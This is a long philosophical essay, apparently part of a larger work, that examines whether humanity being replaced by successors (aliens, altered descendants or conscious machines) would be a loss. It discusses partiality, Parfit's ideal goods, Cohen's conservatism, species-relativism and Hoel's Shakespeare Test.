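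Would the same reasoning excuse racial loyalty? Williams noticed that critically minded people tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups and to favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones, but he did not try to explain why. One likely explanation is that loyalty helps weak groups keep what they have but helps powerful groups take from others. Humans are the powerful group in relation to pigs and hens, but they would be the weak one in relation to visitors or machines that outclassed them. A human who declines to make way for such successors is then more like a Basque who wants Basque-speaking grandchildren than like a segregationist. The comparison holds only while humans are protecting what is theirs, and it would not excuse enslaving successors who had done them no harm.

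### Is shared humanity the right kind of tie?

Most philosophers who accept partiality think that only some relationships justify it. Pugh and colleagues imagine two strangers drowning on one side of a pier and your brother drowning on the other. You may plausibly save your brother rather than the two strangers. If the lone swimmer were a stranger of your own race, your shared race would not justify making the same choice. Anyone who defends partiality towards humans has to explain why sharing a species is more like being brothers than like sharing a race.

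Pugh and colleagues discuss John Cottingham's view that partiality is justified if it has a place in most plausible blueprints for human flourishing. Love of family passes this test, but racial favouritism fails because the evidence suggests that people have more opportunity to flourish without it. Pugh and colleagues worry that Cottingham would have to accept racial favouritism in a world where it did help people to flourish. As an alternative, they consider requiring that the relationship have final value. They also report that Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, another defender of partiality, doubt whether shared humanity qualifies.

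In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his doctoral supervisor, McMahan complains that Williams never asks how strong the tie of species is. McMahan thinks his reason to help a stranger from his own country is not significantly stronger than his reason to help a foreigner. He considers shared species, like shared race, a weak tie, far weaker than the one between parent and child. He adds that even a strong tie affects some reasons much more than others. A father has a much stronger reason to rescue his own child than a stranger's, but his reason not to kill the stranger's child is almost as strong as his reason not to kill his own.

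McMahan was thinking of meat-eating, which he took Williams to be defending, although Williams does say that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies towards animals. Killing a pig harms it, so on McMahan's account loyalty to humans does little to excuse it. By contrast, people who decline to create successors harm nobody. If the successors already exist, as the visitors do, humans who keep having children are withholding a planet from them, which is closer to failing to benefit them than to attacking them. McMahan's distinction therefore leaves room for humans to refuse to make way for successors, but gives almost no justification for destroying peaceful ones.

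The family comparison in *why i am not a successionist*, by Nina Panickssery, relies on a much stronger tie than species. Hardly anyone would swap their relatives for kinder and cleverer strangers. But those relatives are particular people they already know and love, whereas nobody has met the humans missing from Future S.

A closer comparison would be a couple who are planning to have a child. They learn that if they remain childless, strangers across town will have a child who is kinder and cleverer than theirs would have been. Few people would think the couple had to give up their plan. This suggests that people may favour family members who do not exist yet, and can do so without thinking less of the strangers' child. However, the couple want to be parents, and this desire gives them no similar tie to humans born 9,000 years from now. Their children may want children in turn, and so may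 every later generation, so humanity could last a very long time without anyone having a family reason to care about the whole of its future.

Panickssery also says that biology has hardwired her preference for her own kind. A commenter replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who vigorously oppose him, and works hard to set it aside. He is right that being innate does not make a preference acceptable. But people who think hard about their love for their families usually still endorse it, whereas few would endorse an urge to hurt their opponents.

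Pugh and colleagues suggest a basis for partiality that covers the whole species. They say that only humans have shared in the history through which humans developed the capacities that make them persons. They offer this as a sketch that needs more defence, in a discussion of technologies for enhancing humans. They also think that the resulting reasons for partiality are very weak, and apply only once people have met their duties to non-human persons. The suggestion is also hard to apply to the future, because humans born in 9,000 years will have taken no part in anything done so far. They will inherit the results, but other beings might inherit them too.

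### Successors as children

Panickssery would accept a future in which humans disappear through a very gradual change, with each generation coming from the last and endorsing the next. She compares this to the evolution of humans from chimpanzees, and contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She would even consider editing her own genes, one at a time, until she became her own distant descendant, provided she could reflect on and endorse each step, though she is unsure about this.

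The chimpanzees in her comparison never endorsed anything, so their case must seem acceptable because of descent. But a long line of descent can end in beings as strange to their ancestors as any llama. If she would still be loyal to those descendants, she is loyal to a lineage rather than to *Homo sapiens*. Adoption shows that the lineage need not be biological.

Some people might come to feel this way about machines. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines someone who finds a later version of the AI model Claude compassionate, intelligent and poetic. This person prefers it to any children they might have, and lets it carry on as their descendant. A commenter on Panickssery's essay is more cautious. Before accepting any successor, he would want to meet it and feel the kind of joy he feels when watching a child play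 and learn.

Affection alone is not enough, because people can grow attached to things that have no minds. But if the machines do have minds, and humans bring them up, teach them and are loved in return, it is hard to see what a defender of parental partiality could find missing. Grau's everyday concept of a fellow human being might come to include them, as it would include the silicon neighbours. If a chain of parents and children can connect people today with humans thousands of years from now, a similar chain could connect people today with the machines' descendants.

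None of this applies to visitors from another planet, who grew up without humans and owe nothing to human history. Partiality therefore gives people the most reason to resist strangers, and it may give them no reason to resist altered descendants or machines that they have raised as their own, even if all these successors would achieve the same things. A parent who prefers her human child to an artificial sibling would need some other reason to justify that preference.

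### Reasons to resist and the ranking of futures

Partiality does not conflict with the no-loss conclusion. Williams himself says that even if the impartial observer could reliably tell which state of affairs was better, someone would still have to explain what this had to do with what each person should try to do. Pugh and colleagues similarly allow that people can have reason not to change human nature even if the change would in some ways be for the better. Panickssery remarks that it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. Visitors would have the same kind of reason to favour visitors, and an onlooker with no ties to either side would have no such reason to favour either.

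If H and S are equally good, even a slight preference for one's own kind is enough to make choosing H reasonable. Pugh and colleagues' last fire case is similar, because the two people in it have equal claims to rescue. Choosing H would be harder to justify if S were much better. Singer was considering such a case when he said that humans should accept removal, since he supposed that it would prevent much greater misery.

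It is less clear that every human would have a reason to resist. Grau explains that, for Williams, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead there from motives the person already has, which include loyalties and emotional reactions as well as desires. Most people probably have motives that would lead them to resist. But someone like Moravec, who was content to see machines carry on human culture, might deliberate soundly and still feel no loyalty to the species. On Williams's view, loyalty would then give him no reason to resist. The resisters could call him disloyal, but they could not say that he had overlooked a reason that applied to him regardless of his motives.

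Williams's denial that anything is "simply better" is a more fundamental objection. The three premises rank futures from no one's point of view, and he thinks that no such ranking exists. If he is right, the claim that S is no worse than H has no clear sense, rather than being false. The same is true of the claim that replacement would be a terrible loss no matter who was judging. His followers can say only that replacement would be a loss to us, and a supporter of replacement might agree.

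The argument can survive in a more modest form, as a claim about what humans value when they set aside loyalty to their own species. Williams leaves some room for this, since he regards sympathy for other animals as a human disposition that people have reason to extend. Suppose one mathematician cares only that somebody keeps proving good theorems, while another wants humans to prove them. Both judge from a human point of view, but only the second has a reason, as far as mathematics goes, to prefer H to S. They disagree about what makes mathematics worth caring about, and Williams's denial of a cosmic point of view cannot settle that.

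## The second premise: the value lies in what is done

A mathematician who only wants someone to keep proving good theorems accepts the second premise, at least for mathematics. The premise extends this attitude to everything worthwhile. Parfit gives the clearest older version of the idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where it helps to explain why destroying humanity would be so bad.

Parfit compares peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and another that kills everyone. He believes most people see a greater difference between peace and the war with survivors than between the two wars, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is greater. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last 1% might cut off nearly all of civilized history.

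He says that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", which are the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a wholly just world community. They would regret losing the highest achievements of each kind, which they expect in future centuries.

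Future S contains everything that the two groups would regret losing. Someone who cares about the ideal goods could still object to S by adding that the scientists and artists must be human, but nothing in Parfit's description suggests this requirement.

Moral progress fits the premise less well than science does. Successors who had never kept slaves or fought wars would have less progress to make than humans. It seems perverse to count that against them, as we would if the value lay in making progress, but it would count in their favor if the value lay in living justly. So even within the ideal goods, it matters whether the value lies in achieving something or in the way of life that results.

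### When the species survives and something else is lost

Finneron-Burns reaches the premise by asking what the word "humanity" means. The dictionary defines it as all living human beings, so humanity ends when the last one dies. She tests this definition with three cases in which the species survives.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can just about feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would ask what the point was, and she concludes that humanity has ended even though the species survives. Bostrom agrees that reducing humanity to a small population living in misery would be an existential catastrophe, his term for the extinction of intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its prospects.

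The case removes several things at once, including a large population, science and any hope of recovery. But the couple can still love each other, sing, and bury their dead. If they are happy, a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare will say that the world is better with them in it than empty, and it is hard to disagree. The case does show that people want much more from survival than a living member of the species.

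The Stupid Virus takes away everyone's ability to reason but leaves billions of healthy humans. Finneron-Burns also describes a version without a virus, in which people depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. She argues that Parfit's admirers of the ideal goods should think either outcome no better than extinction, because what matters to them is gone in both cases. She is right if they care about nothing else. But if the infected are as contented as well-kept dogs, anyone who thinks that a happy dog makes the world a little better has to say the same about them, even while regretting the loss of science and music.

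In the Hell on Earth scenario, every human lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would not consider humanity to have survived. This is doubtful as a claim about the word "humanity", since prisoners in a camp are still part of humanity. She also raises the more plausible possibility that flourishing gives humanity its value without being part of what humanity is. Either way, the case is awkward for the second premise, because even if these people somehow kept their science going at full strength, their future would still be dreadful.

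Because the species survives in all of these cases, they show only that its survival is not enough. To show that it is also unnecessary, Finneron-Burns needs a case in which the species disappears and everything else continues. She imagines that people upload their minds to machines, or that artificial intelligence becomes conscious. The machines make discoveries, have a culture and feel emotions. They may live longer than humans, feel no physical pain, and have more time for "robot games and leisure".

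Artificial minds with no human past test the premise better than uploads do, because uploads might be the original people in new bodies. Finneron-Burns says that if only the activities matter, people should perhaps stop trying to delay extinction, which will almost certainly happen eventually, and concentrate on ensuring that science, art and flourishing outlast it, by building conscious machines if necessary. Anyone who dislikes this conclusion has to explain why human bodies matter apart from what humans do with them.

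Her own definition of humanity includes human bodies, but we can't tell from a definition how good the outcome is. Someone can agree that the machines are not part of humanity and still think it far better to leave them behind than to leave an empty planet.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, addresses the separate question of what would make extinction wrong. She takes a contractualist approach, which judges conduct by whether people could justify it to each person it affects. She argues that on this approach the pain, death and psychological trauma of existing people can make extinction wrong, but the loss of rational life and civilization cannot. A contractualist can therefore regard the end of science as a great loss while denying that it wrongs anybody.

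### Four candidates

The alternative definition that Finneron-Burns considers, before adding bodies to it, groups achievement, ability and flourishing together. They can come apart, and it helps to separate four things that might make a future valuable:

- Activities are what its inhabitants do, such as looking for a proof.
- Capacities are what they are able to do, whether or not they ever do it.
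- Achievements are what they succeed in doing, usually with difficulty, such as finding the proof.
- Welfare is how well their lives go for them.

The list is not complete. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, for instance, appeals to the final value of humanity itself.

On some theories, welfare overlaps with the other candidates. Parfit distinguishes three accounts of what is best for someone. On the hedonistic theory, it is whatever gives them most happiness, and on the desire-fulfilment theory, it is whatever best fulfils their desires throughout life. On the objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and the list might include knowledge and the development of one's abilities. Someone who holds this last theory and includes knowledge on the list will think a person who learns nothing has less welfare, however cheerful they are. To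 keep the candidates separate, "welfare" in the comparison below means happiness.

Future H and Future S are equal on all four candidates. The candidates give different results only when the successors change, as four altered versions of S show.

The joyless successors do science as well as humans would have, but they enjoy nothing, including the work. The idle successors are as able as humans and very happy, but they never attempt anything hard. The oracle's owners have a machine that produces excellent proofs and symphonies, which they store and never look at. The forgetful successors work as eagerly as any human scientist, but each generation starts from scratch, without knowing that anyone came before. Finneron-Burns takes this last idea from Frick, who imagined it happening to humans.

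| Version of S | Activities | Capacities | Achievements | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyless successors | As in H for science, doubtful for friendship | As in H | As in H for science | Much lower |
| Idle successors | Far fewer | As in H | Almost none | As in H or higher |
| Oracle's owners | Fewer | As in H | The products exist, but the owners achieved little | As in H |
| Forgetful successors | As in H, but always at a beginner's level | As in H | Far fewer | As in H |

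The comparison counts most against the view that the value lies in capacities, since all four versions match H on capacities and yet each seems worse than H in some way. A talent for music that nobody ever uses adds little to a future. Capacities may matter more to how others should treat someone. A sleeping mathematician, for example, has the same claim to rescue as one who is doing mathematics.

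The oracle's owners separate the products of an activity from the activity. Their case has become less fanciful. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe a growing gap between intellectual products and the thought that used to produce them. AI models can now prove difficult theorems without working as human mathematicians do, who might test special cases and then generalise. Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians to meet more and more situations in which the ability to prove a theorem is separate from the reasoning needed to discover and understand the proof. Following the mathematician William Thurston, they say that part of what makes an argument attractive is the understanding it gives, beyond showing that the conclusion follows. A warehouse of unread proofs would lack this part of their value, since nobody would gain understanding from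 them.

Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argues more generally that the product cannot account for the whole value of an achievement, even when it is a cure for cancer or a work of art. She thinks achievements are valuable because they are difficult, and that overcoming difficulty exercises the will, which is good in itself. Games are the purest example. In *Games and the Good*, Thomas Hurka argues that the goal of a game is trivial, so all its value lies in the process. John Tasioulas, in the same paper, thinks the main good in playing games is play, not achievement, which makes the value depend even less on the result.

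This supports the second premise, but if difficulty is what counts, very capable successors could be at a disadvantage. A proof that takes a human ten years of struggle might take a successor a minute, so the successor would achieve less by producing it. It could make up for this by attempting harder problems, if there are enough of them. Difficulty also cannot be all that matters, since nobody would wish a cure for cancer to be harder to find so that finding it would be a greater achievement.

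Most people would think both the joyless and the idle successors' futures worse than H, the first because nobody enjoys it and the second because nobody achieves anything in it. Mogensen illustrates the conflict between happiness and achievement with Achilles, who had to choose between a short, glorious life at Troy and a long, contented one at home. He suggests that the choice is so hard because excellence and well-being are different goods, and neither is merely a means to the other. Hurka's *The Best Things in Life* likewise treats pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship as distinct goods.

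If there are several goods of this kind, the second premise is too narrow. It mentions activities but not the happiness of those who carry them on, so the joyless successors could satisfy it, at least in their science. The obvious repair is to say that a future's value depends only on the activities, achievements and welfare in it, whoever they belong to. The no-loss conclusion still follows for Future S, because the successors match humans in all of these. Real successors would have to match humans in more ways under the repaired premise. If they lacked something that people think successors ought to have, their taking over would be what Torres, in Salon, calls normative extinction. Whether a being without consciousness could carry on the activities at all is a question for the third premise.

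### Adding up achievements

A future with twice as many good paintings as another is not necessarily twice as good, or even better. Mogensen observes that more welfare always seems better, but more achievement may not be. Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement overall if he had stopped making films after *Apocalypse Now* and turned to wine. His later films may be achievements by ordinary standards, but they fall well below the level he had already set.

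Hurka therefore finds it more plausible to average achievements, or to give extra ones less and less weight, than to simply add them up. He also considers a principle on which the first instance of an achievement, such as the first ascent of a mountain, has the most value, and later ones have less and less until they add nothing. Mogensen reads Parfit's passage on the ideal goods as ranking worlds by their highest achievements alone. On that reading, the ordinary work of a million competent scientists would add nothing to a future's value unless it led to something greater.

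H and S contain the same achievements, so any method of combining the value of those achievements gives the same result for both. The method matters when the successors do better or worse than humans. If the average counts, successors who outdo everyone before them improve history as a whole, and mediocre ones make it worse even if they achieve something every day. Successors from another planet may have proved most of our theorems at home long ago, in which case they would add little by proving them again on Earth. But humans would then add equally little by discovering those theorems for themselves.

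### Can the description leave out who takes part?

The argument compares two lists of activities that leave out who does them. A proof is easy to list this way. Friendship can be listed this way too, though it seems harder because a friendship is between particular individuals. The description can include two parties without identifying them. "Two individuals who know each other well, enjoy each other's company and want each other to thrive" fits a pair of humans, a pair of Martians, or one of each.

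Remembering one's dead is a harder case. Successors can mourn their own dead as deeply as humans mourn theirs, so the two lists match for most of the 10,000 years, but they differ at the handover. In Future H, only the last generation has no descendants to remember it. In Future S, the last successors have nobody to remember them, and neither do the last humans, unless the successors regard those humans as their own dead. The loss may also include the remembrance of earlier people, whom the inhabitants of H would have continued to remember as theirs. To match H, the successors must therefore stand in the right relation to the humans who came before them, as well as mourning each other.

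The same is true of many other activities. An article in the New Statesman (2020) notes that philosophy, literature, sport and religion give people's lives meaning partly through their place in an enterprise that spans generations and has its own history. An alien who learned cricket from the last human players, and argues about their old matches, is plausibly carrying on cricket, while one who just invents a game with a bat and a ball is not. People already join traditions that began in other countries, and nothing in the examples so far requires new members to be human. The next objection concerns the separate question of whether some goods are open only to humans.

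The case of the forgetful successors shows that this relation to the past can matter even when everyone belongs to one species. In Frick's original case, each generation is human and has all the usual abilities, but he thinks that much of what people mean by "humanity" has been lost. Finneron-Burns suggests that the loss includes people's connections with those who lived before them and will live after them. If she is right, the word "only" in the second premise needs another qualification, because the value of an activity can depend on its relation to the past, and so partly on who does it, since not everyone has the right relation. A defender of the premise can accept this and require the successors of Future S to inherit human traditions. Visitors with their own traditions who ignored ours would then fail to preserve some of the value, however well they did everything else.

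Perfectionism also threatens the premise. Perfectionists hold that it is good to develop and exercise certain capacities to a high degree, and Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes these as "characteristically human capacities", with rationality as an example. But if rationality and the will are good in whoever has them, the word "human" need not exclude successors, who can exercise both.

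Hurka's narrow perfectionism is harder to extend, because it bases the human good on human nature. Mogensen takes it to be relative to species, so that other kinds of beings have their own good. He applies it to the Eloi, the small and dim descendants of humanity in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. Since the Eloi realise their own nature, the theory seems to imply that there is nothing to regret in evolution's having removed their higher faculties. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. He also points out that the theory does not yet have a way to combine the achievements of different species into a single ranking. Without one, a narrow perfectionist cannot say whether S is worse than H or equally good.

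### Would a more capable successor be worth more?

If a future is good because of what its inhabitants do, beings who do more may seem worth more. Suppose a rescuer can save either a human or a successor who does in an afternoon what takes the human a lifetime. Few people would want that difference in speed to decide who lives.

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether any being could stand above humans morally as humans are usually thought to stand above frogs. A being has moral standing if its interests count for its own sake. A being might have more moral standing than humans if it had much more of whatever gives humans theirs. For a utilitarian, this might be a machine capable of vastly more pleasure; for a follower of Kant, a being with far greater powers of reason; and for someone who values flourishing, a being whose friendships, work and play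 were far richer than any human's.

Schwitzgebel doubts that the inference is so simple. People do not usually think that someone deserves more consideration for feeling more joy and misery than others, or for being more rational or creative. There may be a threshold above which everyone has full and equal standing. Successors far above it would then be humanity's equals, contrary to what Kagan's graded view of moral status seems to imply. Schwitzgebel allows two ways in which successors might still take priority over humans. They might have so much more of the relevant capacity that they differed from humans in kind. Or they might have equal standing in principle but more at stake in practice, as Singer thinks a person has more at stake than a mouse.

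The second premise is compatible with a threshold because it ranks futures, not individuals. A hospital gives a great composer and a bus driver the same care, even though the city would have less music without the composer. Similarly, a future full of very capable successors could be better than Future H because it contained more and better science, even if each successor counted the same as each human. To conclude that those who contribute more have a stronger claim to be rescued, we would need a further principle linking the value of the work to the worth of the worker, and most people reject such a principle among humans.

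Superhuman standing might also depend on a capacity that humans lack altogether. A sea turtle can feel pain but cannot understand cryptocurrency, and humans may be similarly unable to imagine some capacity that matters as much as reason does. People who think standing depends on a single thing, such as pleasure, can dismiss this possibility, but anyone who thinks it depends on several things has no clear reason to assume humans have them all. Similarly, there may be valuable activities that no human could take part in or understand. If there are, successors who merely matched humans would be neglecting the best things they could do.

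Schwitzgebel's remaining possibility makes it unclear how many successors there are. An artificial person might split into a hundred copies at will and later merge again, wholly or in part. It might deserve as much consideration as one person, a hundred, or some number in between, and he thinks there may be no definite answer. This also affects the comparison between H and S, which assumes that there are as many successors as humans. Counting the successors' friendships, unlike counting their proofs, requires knowing how many individuals there are. If the hundred copies spent an evening talking before they merged, it would be hard to say whether they were a group socializing or one person thinking.

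## The objection that humans have a value no substitute could carry

People who say that nothing could replace humanity may mean that some goods are open only to humans, as some sounds are possible only on a violin. Or they may mean that humanity is precious as the particular thing it is, as a family might treasure the violin that a grandmother played. A new instrument that made exactly the same sounds could be used to play the same music, but the family still wouldn't trade the grandmother's violin for it. Both claims conflict with the second premise, but they need different defences.

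### Goods for one species only

In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement, which he defines as raising human abilities far beyond what humans can now do. He relies on a view he calls species-relativism, which holds that experiences and ways of living that one species properly values may have no value for another. Agar thinks that radical enhancement would probably produce beings who are no longer human, and that humans should consider the lives of those beings inferior to their own.

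*The Species-Relativist Argument* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011) reconstructs Agar's argument against radical enhancement. The first premise is that people should promote or honour their own values. The second is that radical enhancement may create beings of another species, whose experiences may lack value for humans. The conclusion is that people should not pursue such enhancement. Agar leaves the first premise unstated, so the blogger supplied it.

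The objection depends on what "value for humans" means. If Agar means only that humans would gain nothing from living as the successors do, then the successors' lives could still be excellent for the successors, and Future S could be as good as Future H. Hay is good for a horse and not for its rider, but the rider can still be glad that the horse has eaten. If Agar means that the successors' lives have no value by human standards, then Future S is worse by those standards, but by the same reasoning Future H might be worse by the successors' standards. Each of these verdicts depends on one group's standards, while the no-loss conclusion is about an agent-neutral ranking.

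Philosophical Disquisitions asks why humans should not switch to a standpoint from which the new lives do have value. Agar answers that boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures. That might explain why humans would find it hard to switch, but it does not show that their standpoint is the right one. He also accepts that species can share some values, and gives pain as an example. The successors in Future S share far more than that, since they pursue the same science, art and friendship as humans. Agar's argument is about beings whose abilities far exceed ours, so it is a better objection to a future that surpasses H than to one that matches it.

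Agar needs to show only that radical enhancement *may* have bad results, because he appeals to the precautionary principle. On this principle, even a small chance of a particularly bad outcome can be reason enough to hold back, and supporters of the activity must show that the outcome won't happen. Neil Manson has pointed out that the principle is a template, and that anyone using it must specify how bad the damage must be, how well people must know that the activity would cause it, and what they should do about it. Agar would specify the damage as lives that lack value for humans, but whether such lives count as damage is the point in dispute. Even if they do, the principle is a guide to how people should act and doesn't rank possible futures.

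The more persuasive examples of human goods are bodily ones. A being that never gets hungry can't enjoy bread, and only a human can have a human childhood. Future S would lack these goods and have others in their place, such as whatever the successors' young enjoy. Anyone who ranks S lower must explain why the human goods are better, beyond the fact that they are human. Otherwise the objection assumes that species itself matters, which contradicts the first premise.

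### Keeping what is already here

The family with the violin does not need to claim that it sounds better than other violins. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends their attitude as a general view about value. G. A. Cohen was a left-wing political philosopher, but he thought it right to have "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even if something more valuable could take its place. He opposed the view that valuable things matter only for the value they contain, which implies that people should trade any of them for something that contains more.

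Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value in it. Something has particular value if everyone should cherish it as the particular valuable thing it is. It has personal value if someone cherishes it because of its relation to them. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the first with Michelangelo's *David* and the second with a wedding dress, which a bride keeps even if she could have a finer one. Cohen also thought that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape them, but his paper is mostly about particular value, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*.

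Pugh et al. imagine that Michelangelo could have destroyed *David* and used its rare material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, Michelangelo should have left *David* alone. A large enough gain can justify a replacement on this view, but even then people should regret what they have lost.

A less flattering explanation, from Philosophy, et cetera (2008), is that love distorts people's preferences in a way that is fortunate but not strictly rational. The blogger's example is people's unwillingness to exchange their loved ones for better relationships with strangers. The blogger complains that Cohen turns this distortion into a principle and applies it even to things nobody has a personal connection with. Cohen's defenders can reply that many people who have never been to Florence would object to the destruction of *David*.

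A second case from Pugh and colleagues weakens that reply. Michelangelo has enough material to carve *Eve* without touching *David*, but right afterwards he thinks of something even better, which he can make only by destroying *Eve*. Far fewer people will mind losing *Eve* than losing *David*, although *Eve* also exists and is beautiful. Pugh et al. conclude that the reluctance to lose *David* comes mostly from its long history and its place in human art. This suggests that existence alone is a weak reason to preserve something, though humanity, with its long history, is more like *David* than *Eve*.

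Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises the other objection that if every existing thing that is valuable for its own sake deserves preserving, people should try to keep sandcastles and chalk drawings forever, and hold on to a pleasant sensation when they could have a better one. Cohen's view also doesn't explain why people would want to restore what they have lost. Suppose that scholars find a forged second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, good enough to be valuable in itself, and can recover the real one only by destroying the forgery. Cohen's principle gives a reason to keep the forgery, because it is the one that exists, but Nebel thinks people's loyalty should be to the original.

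### What exactly would be lost?

Cohen's view counts against Future S only if S loses some existing thing that H keeps. That thing can't be an individual human, because everyone alive today dies in both futures. Neither the humans born in H 5,000 years from now nor the successors in S exist yet, and Cohen's bias gives no reason to prefer one set of merely possible people to another. If anything, the bias counts against the ordinary turnover of generations, which happens as often in H as in S. Pugh and colleagues observe that it gives people a reason to extend existing lives before replacing them with new ones.

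The objection must therefore be about humanity as a whole. All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving, has outlived many generations of fellows because newcomers kept joining. Humanity might persist in a similar way. But a college can also admit new kinds of members. If humanity is something like a shared way of life, it survives in S when the successors join that way of life and carry it on. Humanity is lost in S only if it is the biological species, or a line of descent that the successors do not belong to. A conservative then has to explain why humanity in that sense is what we should preserve, perhaps with the help of Frick's claim that humanity has final value.

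Nebel distinguishes Cohen's conservatism from two other versions. On Samuel Scheffler's version, people have reason to preserve valuable things that they value. Most humans value humanity, so they have a reason to preserve it, but visitors from another planet who feel nothing for humans have none. This turns the objection into a kind of partiality. Nebel himself thinks that people should preserve things for whom life can go well or badly, out of concern for their good. His version protects individual humans but may not protect the species, because it is doubtful that anything can be good or bad for a species.

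Cohen's own version fits the objection best, because a thing's particular value does not depend on who values it. But it may not affect the ranking. When Cohen says that people should sometimes keep a thing rather than replace it with something more valuable, he seems to accept that the replacement would have more value and to deny only that people should make the swap. Pugh et al., however, read him as revising the idea of value, not as adding a rule about conduct. On that reading, the loss of a valuable particular thing could make a whole history worse.

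Suppose that it does. Future H then contains one such loss, when humanity ends after 10,000 years. Future S contains two, because humanity ends early and the successors' civilization ends later. This gives a conservative a reason to rank S below H, even though both futures contain the same activities. The reason doesn't favour humans as such, since it would also count against humans replacing successors who had been here first. So someone can accept the first premise, reject the second on Cohen's grounds, and conclude that replacement would be a loss. But S also contains two valuable civilizations where H contains only one, so ranking S lower requires the further assumption that the second civilization's beginning doesn't make up for its ending.

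### Imperfection, diversity and naturalness

Shiller also considers whether imperfection might make humans hard to replace. Perhaps lives need obstacles and a real chance of failure, and flawless successors would be happy without achieving anything meaningful. He replies that their makers could give them flaws, such as a limited lifespan, a weakness for gambling, or a neurotic insecurity that mostly ruins their search for love. It would be a remarkable coincidence, he argues, if humans already had the best possible set of faults. He adds that parents don't teach their children to handle money badly so that becoming solvent later will mean more to them.

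The reply works if flaws matter only because they improve the lives of those who have them. But it is weaker than it looks. Evolution is unlikely to have found the best mixture of faults, but that does not make engineers likely to find it. It is also odd for a designer to give someone a gambling problem for that person's own benefit. A climber might feel that the challenge had been artificial if she learned that someone had placed every loose rock on the mountain to make her day more rewarding.

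Cohen wanted to keep some human faults for a different reason, which Shiller's reply does not address. He asked whether he would want genetic engineers to remove envy from humanity, and said he would not want to eliminate *all* of our bad features, partly, he suspected, because they are part of what makes humans the particular creatures we cherish. Giving envy to our successors would not preserve those creatures, just as putting a matching scratch on a new violin would not save the grandmother's. But not every fault is worth cherishing, and someone whose envious brother has cheated her might be glad to see envy removed.

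Humanity might also be worth saving for the sake of diversity, just as people try to save gorillas and blue whales even though these animals may not live as well as the average human. Shiller replies that artificial successors could vary much more than humans do, since humans all share roughly the same body, psychology and goals. He adds that humanity has done enormous damage to natural diversity, and that a well-run artificial population might return much of the Earth to its natural state.

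The reply succeeds against someone who wants the world to contain as many kinds of things as possible, but it does less to satisfy someone who wants to preserve the kinds that already exist. Visitors may still miss a museum's only Vermeer even if selling it paid for twelve very different paintings and made the collection more varied.

Shiller also suggests that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives merely for the sake of diversity. This is hard to reconcile with his own observation that people with lives worth living benefit from the choice to create them. A human born for the sake of diversity would have little reason to complain if her life were good and she could not have existed otherwise.

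His last suggestion is to keep a token number of humans in small communities. He thinks that if preserving a species has value in itself, having more humans than that probably doesn't matter. This might satisfy someone who values humanity only as a biological species. It would disappoint anyone who cares about what humans have built, because a few villages could not support an orchestra, a particle physics laboratory and a national literature. It is also a concession, because the species would survive and humanity would be shrunk rather than completely replaced.

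Shiller accepts that designed successors can never be natural, if "natural" means produced by undirected natural forces, but he calls it ad hoc to make naturalness a chief virtue. However, if H and S are equal in everything else, even a minor value in being natural would make S worse. The idea also isn't entirely ad hoc, since many people prefer a wild forest to a planted one that looks the same.

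A better reply is that naturalness does not favour humans in particular. Visitors who had evolved on another planet would be as natural as humans are, so nothing of this kind would be lost if they took over. Smallpox was also natural, which suggests that being natural does not make something valuable. And if naturalness gave a life extra value, the life of a child whose parents had used genetic screening would presumably be worth slightly less than the life of a child whose parents had not, which few people would accept.

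### Keeping the future human

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defends humanness more directly in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He thinks that being human has moral value in itself, beyond happiness. He cites *Brave New World*, whose drugged citizens are happy but live in a dystopia. He also describes the plaster casts at Pompeii of people who died holding hands and mothers who died sheltering their children, and he says that we are connected to them by a thread that must not be cut.

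These examples support the value of how people live and relate to one another, rather than the value of the species. The citizens of *Brave New World* are human, but as Hoel himself says, they lack human relationships and ways of living, so the novel illustrates the same point as the Stupid Virus. The figures at Pompeii move people because of what they were doing when they died. If archaeologists on another planet found two creatures of an unknown kind that had died sheltering their young, many people would feel the same thread.

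Hoel admits that it is hard to say what counts as human, and proposes the Shakespeare Test. A future civilization passes if it still reflects aspects of Shakespeare's work and can still appreciate it. He thinks three possible futures are likely to fail. In one, rich parents design brilliant children who look down on other people as Neanderthals. In another, machines behave intelligently but have no experiences, so they cannot appreciate a play. In the third, human minds merge into a single planetary mind. Humans who had eliminated disease and death, or settled other planets, could still pass.

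The successors in Future S could also weep over *King Lear*, since they have friends and children and carry on human art. The test therefore gives no reason to rank S below H. It measures whether a civilization is intelligible to us, and Martians might pass it while some of our own descendants failed. Hoel's worry about unconscious machines is serious, but it belongs with the third premise.

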